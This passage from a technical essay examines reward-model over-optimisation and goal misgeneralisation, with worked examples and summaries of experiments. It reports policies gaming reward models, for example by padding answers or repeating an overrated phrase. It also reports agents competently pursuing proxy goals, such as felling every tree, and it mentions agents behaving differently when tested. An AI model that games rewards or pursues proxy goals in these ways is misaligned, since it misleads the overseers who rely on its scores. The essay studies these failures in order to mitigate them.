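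Taken at face value, these experiments suggest that reward models can become much more robust while losing half a point of accuracy or less. But that is the loss from removing only part of their reliance on unstable features, because none of these models is invariant. The tie-trained Llama scored 92% with the spurious link intact and 83% with it removed, and Crome's accuracy dropped by 15 points when the researchers edited the answers.

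Removing one unstable feature can also add little training error because another takes its place. Suppose the reward model in the length example has a third cue, the number of headings, which is exactly as informative as length in training. An unrestricted model gives the fact check a weight of 0.1 and length and headings 0.4 each. If the developer removes length, the best model without it raises the weight on headings to 0.67. The table shows the squared errors.

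| Deployment | All three cues | Length removed | Fact check only |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Length loses its link to value | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Headings lose their link to value | 0.34 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Both lose their links | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

When a developer tests only for length bias and removes length from the reward model, the error falls from 0.34 to 0.17. This gives up 0.07 in performance, compared with 0.40 for full invariance. If headings then lose their link to value, the new model does much worse than the original, because it puts most of its weight on headings, while the original spread its weight more widely.

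This problem is most serious for methods such as PRISM that need a list of features. Crome and tie training can reduce the weight on features that nobody has named, provided that the answers in the added ties happen to differ in those features. Crome was not trained on the edits in reWordBench, so its gains there are good evidence that it generalises beyond its training examples. But the benchmark consists mainly of edits that somebody thought of, and most are fairly superficial. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that robustness to entirely new kinds of spurious feature remains an open question. Crome also did better in their tests of choosing the best of up to 32 answers, but the share of harmful answers rose with the number of candidates for every reward model they tried.

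Held-out accuracy is an imperfect measure of how much performance a reward model loses when unstable features are removed, because it measures how often the model agrees with the judgements in the dataset. If those judgements favour long answers for the wrong reasons, a model that stops rewarding length will lose accuracy without becoming worse at recognising quality, and the measured loss will be too high. The measured loss will be too low if the model has merely switched to another proxy.

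There is one good reason to expect even full invariance to reduce accuracy only slightly. In the length example, dropping length reduced accuracy less when the fact check was more precise. Reward models built on more capable language models may therefore lose less accuracy, at least on questions where they can judge the content. On questions too hard for the model to check, surface features may be most of the evidence it has, so removing them would reduce accuracy the most.

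In a more informative experiment, one team would plant several spurious features in the training data, and a second team would remove what it could without knowing what they were. The first team would then reverse each feature separately to measure how much the model still relied on it, including features the second team never suspected. That remaining reliance could be compared with the accuracy lost under training conditions.

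## What happens to the shift when a policy is optimised against the reward model?

The shifts considered so far do not depend on the model's errors. A change of season, for example, alters the weather regardless of where a model of bicycle rentals is inaccurate, so the new conditions may not expose any of its weak points. Optimising a policy against a reward model causes a shift that does depend on the model's errors, because developers use its scores to produce the answers it will score next. The answers change in ways that raise the score, which can mean improving or containing more of something the model overrates. The size of the shift depends on optimisation pressure, meaning how hard the developer trains or selects for a high score.

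### Best-of-n selection in the length example

In the length example, the best model in training scores an answer at S/6 + 2P/3, where S is a fact check and P is length. The invariant model scores it at S/2. Suppose a developer draws 16 answers from the training conditions and keeps the one with the highest score. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so

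expected true value of the kept answer = 1.77 × correlation between score and true value.

The correlation is 0.91 for the model that uses length and 0.71 for the invariant model, which gives expected values of 1.61 and 1.25.

Selection has already shifted the answers, making the kept answer too long for its value by 0.32 on average, about two thirds of a standard deviation of the noise in length. This does no harm because the trained weights account for it, and the kept answer's average score equals its expected value, 1.61. Choosing from more candidates from the same supply only raises the expected value, which reaches 2.14 with 64 candidates.

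Reinforcement learning also changes the supply of answers. If the policy learns to pad only some answers, regardless of their value, length becomes a noisier sign of value. If w is the noise variance of length, which is 1/4 in training, the correlation between score and value is 5/√(26 + 16w). The table shows the result of picking the best of 16 answers.

| Noise variance of length, w | Average score of the kept answer | Its true value | True value if the invariant model picks |
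|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (as in training) | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1.91 | 1.36 | 1.25 |
| 1.5 | 2.08 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 2.79 | 0.93 | 1.25 |

The score rises down the table while the true value falls, so a developer who watches only the score will think training is going well. The advantage of using length is gone at w = 1.5. The two models already tie at w = 1 on squared error, which is more sensitive to overestimation than ranking is.

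Optimisation pressure can increase without adding noise. A developer who goes from 16 to 64 candidates gets a higher expected value if w stays at 1/4, but if w rises to 4, the expected value drops from 1.61 to 1.24. If the policy instead pads every answer by the same amount, the choice among the 16 doesn't change, because each extra unit of length adds 2/3 to every score without adding any value.

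### Why the shift points at the errors

When a developer trains a policy to maximise its average score minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy, the ideal result has a simple form:

new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(score / β).

If two answers are equally good but the reward model overrates one by 1 point, optimisation multiplies that answer's probability by an extra factor of exp(1/β). *CriticHack* (2026) uses this formula to predict which errors in visual reward models a robot's training will amplify.

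 The tests in *CriticHack* (2026) also showed how evaluation before training can mask errors on the very cases that training then amplifies.

An invented example shows how sharp the effect can be. Suppose ordinary answers all score 0, but one answer in 10,000 contains a stock phrase that the reward model overrates by 10 points. The phrase adds only 0.01 to the model's average squared error, and a test set of 10,000 answers would contain about one case. Best-of-16 selection meets the phrase 0.16% of the time, and best-of-10,000 selection 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning can make it the normal answer:

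| Penalty weight β | Share of answers with the phrase | KL divergence from the start | Average score | Average gain in true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5% | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 69% | 5.7 | 6.9 | 0 |
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | 9.2 | 10.0 | 0 |

The phrase is rare with a penalty of 2 but appears in most answers when the penalty is halved to 1. More generally, according to Lamparth and colleagues, Fluri and colleagues prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) that a bound on a reward model's expected error cannot in general guarantee low regret for the policy trained on it. Even with a KL penalty, regret can be high despite low expected error when the trained policy concentrates on answers that the starting policy rarely gives.

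*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy exploited this pattern until training collapsed.

### Measurements of over-optimisation

The standard measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every stage of training, so the paper uses a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and Gao et al. trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

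The gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the gold score:

- best-of-n selection: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to each reward model, and β is unrelated to the penalty weight. By these formulas, the gold score under best-of-n selection peaks at a quarter of the KL divergence at which the gain is entirely lost. Under reinforcement learning, the corresponding figure is about 14%. The score therefore falls more slowly than it rises, which gives a developer some time to notice the decline if they have a measure other than the proxy score.

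Larger proxy models and more data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation than a smaller one but did not over-optimise more, and its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

Direct Preference Optimization and similar methods have no separate reward model to exploit, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning fits them too. Correcting for length did not reduce the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

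More recent work has asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model training as a choice among answers with independent, normally distributed values. They prove that the gain over the starting policy is at most

σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of true value, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. Even if every answer is relevant (p = 1), raising M from 1,000 to 1,000,000 raises the useful K only from 7.6 to 14.5. A thousand times more data thus supports less than twice the divergence.

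Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. A curve of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation. The researchers trained the proxies on answers from the same policy they then optimised, so the experiments began with no shift. The theory assumes that comparing two answers reveals nothing about any third answer. Real reward models generalise, so they learn more from their data but also extend their mistakes to answers nobody compared.

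Optimising a policy against a reward model does not always lower the true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in which the true reward can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the outset, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the reward model overrates the answers that optimisation favours.

### Corrections that pass the test and fail under selection

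If selection pushes answers towards a reward model's errors, removing a known error first seems sensible. Lamparth and colleagues tested whether published length corrections still work under best-of-n selection. They generated 64 candidate answers per prompt with a small language model, applied each correction to five reward models, and selected the answer that each corrected model scored highest.

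One correction fits a curve that predicts an answer's score from its length, then subtracts the prediction from the score. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, it cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers, so it worked by the usual test.

But best-of-n selection only compares answers to the same prompt. Measured within prompts, the correlation was larger in size after correction than before in three of the four newer reward models, and in all four on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

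| Reward model | AlpacaEval, before | AlpacaEval, after | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | −0.061 | −0.099 | +0.030 | +0.146 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.022 | +0.112 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | −0.005 | +0.134 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | −0.024 | +0.074 |

On AlpacaEval, three of the models switched from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones, while on GSM8K all four ended up favouring longer answers. A plausible explanation is that the correction removes the average relation between score and length across prompts, which can differ from the relation within a prompt. If some kinds of question get both longer answers and higher scores, subtracting the overall trend penalises long answers to any one question too much.

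The effect on quality was mixed and mostly small. In length-controlled comparisons on AlpacaEval, the corrected models' choices beat the uncorrected models' choices 48.2% and 48.7% of the time for two models, and between 50.1% and 51.2% of the time for the other three. One model's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.6 points. A different correction, which removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal representation, brought the within-prompt correlation closer to zero for all five models on AlpacaEval and improved the win rate for four. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports higher length-controlled win rates and shorter outputs under best-of-n selection with a reward model trained to track what the prompt asks for. So corrections can still work when the reward model selects the answers,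 but a test on a fixed set of answers doesn't show which ones will.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that tests on fixed data cannot always show whether correcting a reward model will help once a policy is trained against it. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction, true reward and test data, so every possible test on that data gives the same result. Only the starting policy differs. After training, the correction raises the true reward in two cases and lowers it in the other two. In one case of each pair, it also changes how much of another unstable feature the policy's answers contain. Measuring the true reward and the other features on the trained policy's answers distinguishes the four cases.

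They also ran reinforcement learning with a length penalty, using four random seeds per setting and a KL penalty throughout. The strongest length penalty cut the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens (words or pieces of words). Accuracy on multiple-choice questions held steady, but accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the policy's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Without the length penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed at their starting levels. They infer that optimisation pressure shifted from length to confidence, which fits other evidence that reward models give hedged answers lower scores. However, they did not directly measure how much this reward model relies on confidence, and the 95% interval for the 41% trivia accuracy is wide, from 29% to 52%.

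### A limit on policy change as a shift bound

The usual response is to keep the policy close to its starting point, with either the KL penalty or a cap on the divergence. If the reward model is accurate near the start, a policy that stays there should be safe. Such a cap is a shift bound, and it is attractive because the developer can enforce it instead of having to guess how the world will change.

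In the length example the bound works well. Suppose the starting policy writes answers like those in the training data. Widening the noise variance of length from 1/4 to w, with everything else unchanged, takes a divergence of at least

½ (4w − 1 − ln 4w).

At w = 1.5, where the model that uses length loses its advantage, the divergence is 1.6. A cap below 1.6 therefore keeps the policy out of the region where the invariant model would pick better answers. Reaching w = 4 takes a divergence of 6.1.

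The cap limits distance from the starting policy, but the reward model's accuracy depends on distance from its training data. If the starting policy already pads at random, so that w = 4 before any optimisation, the invariant model picks better answers even under a cap of zero. Developers who reuse a public reward model with their own policy face this mismatch to some degree.

A KL limit also charges for rarity and takes no account of whether the answers are good. The divergence needed to do something in every answer is the logarithm of one over its starting frequency:

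| How often the starting policy does it | KL divergence if the policy always does it |
|---|---|
| In half of answers | 0.7 |
| In one answer in 10 | 2.3 |
| In one answer in 10,000 | 9.2 |

Picking the best of 16 answers gives a divergence of 1.8 from the starting policy, by the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n. A policy that flatters the user in a tenth of its answers can shift to flattering in all of them with a slightly larger divergence. A limit on divergence also discourages excellent answers that the starting policy rarely writes.

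A KL penalty makes it futile to exploit a reward model with highly improbable text. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a search for token sequences that the reward model Starling 7B-alpha would score highly. The best sequence found was so improbable that using it in just 1% of answers would take a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by less than 0.03.

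Whether the penalty works in general depends on how often extreme errors occur. Kwa and colleagues write the score as true value plus error, and call a distribution light-tailed if extreme values are exponentially rare. If error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then loosening the penalty raises true value without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can get a high average score with almost no divergence and almost no gain in true value.

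The policy can exploit the reward model by giving an extremely overrated answer on rare occasions. Suppose 1/t³ of answers score above t, and the policy raises that share to 1/t.

| Threshold t | Share of answers above t at the start | Share after training | Rise in average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1.34 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 | 1.48 | 0.08 |
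| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.50 | 0.01 |

The rise in the score hardly changes from row to row, but the divergence shrinks towards zero, so no positive cap on the divergence prevents the trick.

Kwa and colleagues found that the two open reward models they examined looked light-tailed, based on 30,000 random sequences and 16,000 sequences written by a language model. This is reassuring about this particular failure, although sampling reveals little about the far tail and both models are now old. But if tails are light and errors are independent of value, over-optimisation should not happen, and Gao and colleagues had seen it happen. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on value.

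In one example, the reward model is exactly right about very good and very bad answers but makes large random errors about mediocre ones, those with values between −1 and 1. The errors average zero at every value. As selection gets harder, nearly all the top scores go to overrated mediocre answers. The paper gives the limit of their average value as 0, but the formula gives 1, the top of the mediocre range. With either limit, harder selection eventually stops raising the average value.

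### A guarantee that runs out

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, replace the assumptions about tails with one about correlation. They call a score a proxy if it has a positive correlation, r, with true reward on the starting policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the score leaves the policy with less true reward than it started with. Their main theorem states that

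gain in true reward ≥ (gain in score − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r.

Both gains are in standard deviations under the starting policy. χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which puts a much heavier penalty than KL divergence does on answers that the new policy gives far more often than the old one.

Best-of-n selection has a χ² of (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), so the guarantee is easy to work out for the length example, where r = 0.91.

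| Candidates, n | True value if the answers otherwise stay as in training | Least value the theorem guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 1.61 | 0.73 |
| 64 | 2.14 | 0.07 |

Beyond about 70 candidates, the theorem guarantees no improvement. The last column is low because it covers any true reward with the same correlation, including one under which all the reward model's errors are among the top-scoring answers. Moderate selection is therefore better than hard selection for a developer who knows only the correlation.

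The same theorem gives no guarantee for the invariant model with 16 candidates, because that model's correlation with value is lower. Its expected value of 1.25 depends instead on the causal knowledge that the fact check will keep working as it did in training. Limiting policy change and using an invariant model therefore protect against shift for different reasons, and a developer can combine them.

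So far the limit has applied to one answer at a time. An agent that takes many actions can stay close to its starting policy at each step and still end up somewhere very different. If 1,000 actions each add a divergence of 0.01, the whole run has a divergence of 10, as much as picking the best of 60,000 answers. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no limit on action-by-action change can guarantee an improvement in true reward. They instead limit the change in occupancy, which is how often the policy reaches each situation and takes each action there.

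Their experiments show the difference in a simulator of diabetes patients, where the proxy reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. Each number is the median of five runs, in thousands, and higher is better.

| Policy | True reward |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy with no limit | −599.0 |
| Limit on actions (KL) | −73.4 |
| Limit on occupancy (χ²) | −47.6 |
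| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 |

The limit on actions prevented the disaster but did not improve on the starting policy. Slightly smaller doses at each step had looked like a small change, but the patients' glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range. The two kinds of limit are the same for single answers from a language model. In that setting, the χ² penalty raised the true reward from 16.37 to 16.94 and the KL penalty raised it to 16.81, but the gap between the two penalties is within the variation between runs.

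These results show each penalty at its best strength, which the researchers found by measuring the true reward. A developer usually can't do that, and the right strength may be very small. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model's accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of training, while the logged KL divergence was still below 0.01. Training software often logs the average per token. If this figure was a per-token average, the divergence over a 400-token answer would be nearly 3, so the cap on divergence may have been looser than it looked. By the end of training, 141 of 320 test answers had gone from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. The answers were also 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

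## Does the same tradeoff hold for the goals an agent learns?

A reward model that overrates length misjudges each answer separately, whereas an agent's error at one step changes the situation it faces at the next. The statistical problem is the same, because rewards can't distinguish two goals that call for the same behaviour throughout training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if the two goals differ substantially, these rewards may produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong one outside training. The proof doesn't show how often this happens.

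Squared error doesn't capture the damage an agent does, which also depends on how good it is at reaching its goal and on whether anyone can undo the results.

### The first experiments

Langosco, Koch and colleagues ran the founding experiments in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using video games with automatically generated levels. In CoinRun, the coin is normally at the end of the level. When the researchers placed it randomly, the agent generally ran past it.

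They then trained a series of agents, varying the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin. Moving the coin in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and moving it more often helped further. For comparison, they worked out how often an agent that ignores the coin would run into it by accident. Even the agents trained only with the coin at the end missed it less often than such an agent would.

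Although this might suggest that the agents cared about the coin a little, it probably had almost no weight in what they learned. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later experiment in which the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%, but notes that the trained agent may simply have been better at avoiding monsters and lava. When Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment for *Goal Misgeneralization*, making the coin invisible hardly changed the agent's score.

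Variation did not always help as quickly. In a maze game where the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the agent learned to go to the corner. Langosco and colleagues widened the region in which the cheese could appear, but the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. In another maze, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training rewards had not specified whether colour or shape mattered.

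One system can also learn two different proxies. The CoinRun agent was trained with a critic, a network that estimates future reward, and an actor, a network that chooses the moves. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level. When the researchers made that wall passable, the actor ran through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there.

### When skill makes the outcome worse

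Shah and colleagues trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in the right order, often with an expert to follow. They then replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the worst order. The agent followed the bot and was repeatedly penalised, although it could observe its own rewards, and it did far worse than an agent moving at random. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a much less harmful failure.

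The simplest example has no neural network. An assistant learns from Alice's past bookings how much she cares about price, stops and night flights. Two bookings fit her real preferences, but they also fit a taste for expensive night flights. If the assistant infers that taste and searches for the flight that best matches it, it books the worst flight on offer, so picking one at random would usually be better.

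An agent's growing skill can also cause the shift. Another agent earned rewards by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. While the agent was clumsy, chopping more was always better, so the rewards were consistent with both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". Once it became skilled, it cut down every tree in most copies of the environment and got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers set the regrowth rate of an empty forest to zero, the trees never came back.

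The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise warns that more capable systems could pursue misaligned goals more effectively. These experiments show how such failures happen but not how often, because Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to fail.

### Training agents for the worst case

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, ask how rarely training can include situations that separate a proxy from the intended goal before the agent learns the wrong goal. In their running example, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. They call a level "distinguishing" if heading for the corner can be a bad way to get the cheese.

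Standard training maximises the average reward. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, 2% of training levels are distinguishing, and training stops at any policy within a tolerance of 0.05 of the best average. A mouse that always heads for the corner loses reward only on the distinguishing levels, so it loses at most 0.02 on average and training may stop there. If every deployment level is distinguishing and the mouse loses 0.8 on each, its average loss is 0.8. By the first theorem, training can accept such a policy whenever the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the tolerance.

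The alternative is to minimise the worst-case expected regret. Regret here is the reward an agent misses in a level compared with the best policy. An adversary looks for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on them. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary can keep placing the cheese outside the corner until the mouse learns to follow it.

By the second theorem, a policy within a tolerance ε of the lowest worst-case regret is within ε of the best possible reward under any mixture of levels. Ordinary training levels are one such mixture, so in theory this protection reduces reward on them by at most ε. The length example had no such guarantee because the reward model could not observe an answer's true value, and length helped predict it. The mouse can see the whole maze, so the corner gives it no extra information about where the cheese is.

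The experiments testing this used three games on a 13-by-13 grid. The proxy was a corner in the first game and a dish that usually held the cheese in the second. In the third, the mouse earned rewards by opening chests with keys. Training levels mostly had 3 keys and 10 chests, while test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that had learned to collect keys wasted time collecting more than it could use. The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from one in 100,000 to one in 10.

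Ordinary training drew levels from this fixed supply. One worst-case method stored 4,096 high-regret levels and replayed them. A second, called ACCEL, also made edited copies of stored levels. In the main experiments, its edits could move walls but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. The methods estimated regret using either the best score so far on a level or an exact calculation of the best possible score.

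| Game | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed | Worst-case training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | about 10% | Every version succeeded at 1%, some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a dish | about 1% | Most versions succeeded at lower shares |
| Keys and chests | about 10% | Success depended on how well the method estimated regret |

ACCEL with exact regret held up in all three games at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000. With estimated regret, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests game. A mouse rarely gets a high score by chance when chests are scarce, so the adversary relied on a poor estimate of the best score when choosing levels.

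The researchers also tried a version of ACCEL whose edits could put the cheese anywhere, and it succeeded even when the original supply contained no distinguishing levels. The developer therefore needs a generator that can produce situations where the proxy fails, but doesn't need to know what the proxy is.

### What this training costs

In the two cheese games, every method earned high rewards on ordinary levels, whatever the share of distinguishing levels in training. The same was true of the keys-and-chests game, except when training contained only distinguishing levels. These experiments show no clear loss of ordinary performance. The main drawback was computing time, which rose from about 40 to 80 minutes per run in the cheese games and from 60 to 110 in the keys-and-chests game. More ordinary training was not an adequate substitute. In the dish game, 1.5 billion steps of it gave less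 protection at the lowest shares of distinguishing levels than most worst-case methods gave within 200 million.

The choice of regret matters. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained agents against an adversary that picked the levels with the lowest reward. About 80% of the levels it stored were mazes where the mouse could not reach the cheese, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels. The agents learned little and failed even on ordinary levels. Selecting by regret avoids this problem because no policy can do better in an impossible maze, so regret there is zero.

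But worst-case training can lower average reward when the agent cannot see everything it needs. Suppose a mouse has time to search one of two closed rooms, and in training the cheese is in the left room 90% of the time. Always going left earns 0.9 on average. The policy with the lowest worst-case regret picks a room at random and earns 0.5 wherever the cheese is, so full protection lowers the average reward in training by 0.4. The theorem for partly hidden environments adds a term to its bound to allow for this loss, and here that term is exactly 0.4.

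If the developer knows the cheese will be in the left room at least 60% of the time, the mouse should always go left, which gives an expected reward of at least 0.6. The tradeoff is the same as for predictors, and a bound helps in the same way.

A mouse that wants cheese treats the left room as evidence of where the cheese is, so it would go right if it smelled cheese there. A mouse whose goal is the left room would ignore the smell, but the two behave identically in training. Relying on a proxy as evidence can be worth the risk because better evidence can correct it. Having the proxy as a goal brings no such benefit once the agent can see what the proxy stands for, though that goal may still be easier to learn.

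The theorems also assume that the reward is correct in the rare levels the adversary finds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in those levels. With a learned reward model, an adversary searching for high regret could find levels where the model is wrong and train the agent on them.

### Language-model agents

Experiments on language models are fewer and less systematic. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten example dialogues in which the model asked for the values of two unknowns and then computed a sum. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it generated the question "What's 6?" before the answer. Gopher had apparently picked up the goal of asking at least one question, without any reinforcement learning on the task.

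*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests a language-model agent that had to cross a grid to reach a goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. The researchers also tried grids where the key opened nothing, including one with two equally short routes to the goal and a key on one of them. These useless keys systematically influenced the agent's behaviour. The researchers conjecture that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games and did not consistently suppress this association in favour of the goal in its instructions.

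This looks like a small pull towards a proxy, and it does no harm on the grid with two equal routes. But the agent moved around a small grid, so a developer can't infer from the result what such a pull would do in a week of software work. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, warns that over a long run even a small gap between the intended and the learned goal can affect many later actions before anyone notices. It adds that reward models that check individual reasoning steps have been shown to work mainly in mathematics, which doesn't show that they can detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long run.

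### Can a goal rest partly on a proxy?

A predictor can give a proxy a small weight. Whether a goal can do the same is partly an empirical question, and the most direct evidence comes from Brown and Young (2026), *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained small maze agents to reach objects with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then trained some of them again on another object. They tested the agents in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object the agents reached first.

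The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and used the scores to predict which of two objects an agent would reach more often. The predictions were correct for 89.73% of held-out pairs. Adding up weights for each object's colour and shape also approximated the scores well. Brown and Young derived a rule for how these weights change in training, in which the weights on the rewarded object's features rise until its score reaches a fixed target.

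Suppose the target is 4, all features are equally easy to learn, and an agent first trains on red crosses. Red and cross each get a weight of 2. If the agent then trains on black crosses, the score starts at 2 because the cross already has a weight of 2, and training adds 1 to black and 1 to cross. Red keeps its weight of 2. Given a red ring and a black ring, the agent would choose the red one 73% of the time, although the second stage rewarded only black. Brown and Young observed both effects in their agents. Old goals persisted, and a familiar feature slowed the learning of a new one.

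A learned goal can therefore be a mixture, at least in these agents. Shah and colleagues found something similar in a game where an agent collected apples and picked up shields against monsters. Agents trained on short episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields after destroying the monsters. They also collected apples, so their behaviour fell between the intended goal and a pure preference for shields. This may not hold for goals that don't break down into features. Brown and Young also used only one type of network and trained each agent once.

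### Does a small weight mean a small loss?

Let V be the intended goal and P the proxy, both totalled over the agent's whole run. Suppose the agent maximises

(1 − w) × V + w × P,

where w is a small weight. It will give up some V only if the extra P makes up for it. Compared with the plan that is best for V, its loss therefore satisfies

loss in V ≤ w/(1 − w) × extra P the agent can obtain.

If w is 1% and the agent can gain at most one unit of P, even a perfect optimiser loses at most 0.0101 units of V. This is the best argument that small weights are harmless. But the amount of P an agent can gain may grow with its abilities. The harm depends on the size of the shift as well as the weight, as Moya and colleagues found for predictors, and an agent can partly control the size of the shift.

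In the keys-and-chests game, Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe a goal that rewards the mouse for keys as well as chests. Suppose the mouse has one chest left to open, already has a key for it, and can see a spare key ten steps out of its way. Rewards lose 0.1% of their value with each step of delay, as in the experiments, so the detour reduces the chest's value by about 1%. A weight on keys of just over 1% would make the mouse take the detour. With seven spare keys, each needing its own detour, it would collect them all and lose about 7% of the chest's value. This loss is small, though the mouse's behaviour looks quite different. But if new keys kept appearing, the mouse would never open the chest.

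The first condition is therefore how much of the proxy is available, and the second is whether the proxy has diminishing returns. Suppose an agent divides a budget between V and P, with a weight of 1% on P. In the table, "diminishing" means the benefit grows with the logarithm of spending, and "steady" means each unit spent adds the same benefit.

| Budget | V steady, P diminishing | Both diminishing | V diminishing, P steady |
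|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% spent on P | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 1% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.0001% | 1% | 99% |

If a more capable agent is one with a larger budget, greater capability makes the weight harmless in the first column but dominant in the last, where the agent spends 99 units on V and everything else on P, however large the budget is. Diminishing returns therefore help only if they apply to the proxy, and they make things worse if they apply only to the intended goal. If both returns are steady, the agent spends nothing on P until a unit of budget buys 99 times as much P as V, and everything on P beyond that point.

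People may not mind the last column if the extra resources are new. They still get 99 units, about as much as from the agent with a budget of 100. They lose more if the agent gets its larger budget by taking things people already use.

The third condition is whether mistakes are reversible. If an agent makes a serious mistake on 0.1% of days and someone repairs the damage by the next morning, the agent loses 0.1% of its value. If each mistake instead ends all future value, the agent loses about 37% of its value over 1,000 days and 90% over 10,000. The inequality still applies, because V counts the whole run. But the mistakes may come from poor skill or from a goal that developers meant to correct later, and neither fits the formula. The agent that cut down all its trees learned to spare them only after none were left, and by then they could not grow back.

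On the other side of the argument, *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a theorem by Skalse and colleagues to show how demanding a safe proxy is. A pair of reward functions is "unhackable" if raising one can never lower the other. If the agent can use any policy, including ones that choose at random, two functions that rank policies differently can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. So nearly any weight on a proxy, however small, will sometimes favour a change that lowers V. The theorem doesn't establish how much V falls, so it is compatible with the inequality. Unhackable pairs also exist when the agent has only a limited set of policies.

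Behaviour can also make a small weight look large. On the grid with two equal routes, a strong optimiser with the slightest preference for keys would take the route with the key every time and lose nothing. To estimate the weight, a tester would have to lengthen that route until the agent switches to the other one, assuming that the agent doesn't behave differently when tested.

The inequality also requires the mixture to include the intended goal. In CoinRun, the coin seems to have had almost no weight, so the agent could lose all of the coin's value whenever the coin was out of the way. If V is the output of a reward model, the agent can also exploit the model's errors, as policies do under over-optimisation, and a small w does not protect against that.

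## Can the deployment shift of advanced AI be bounded in advance?

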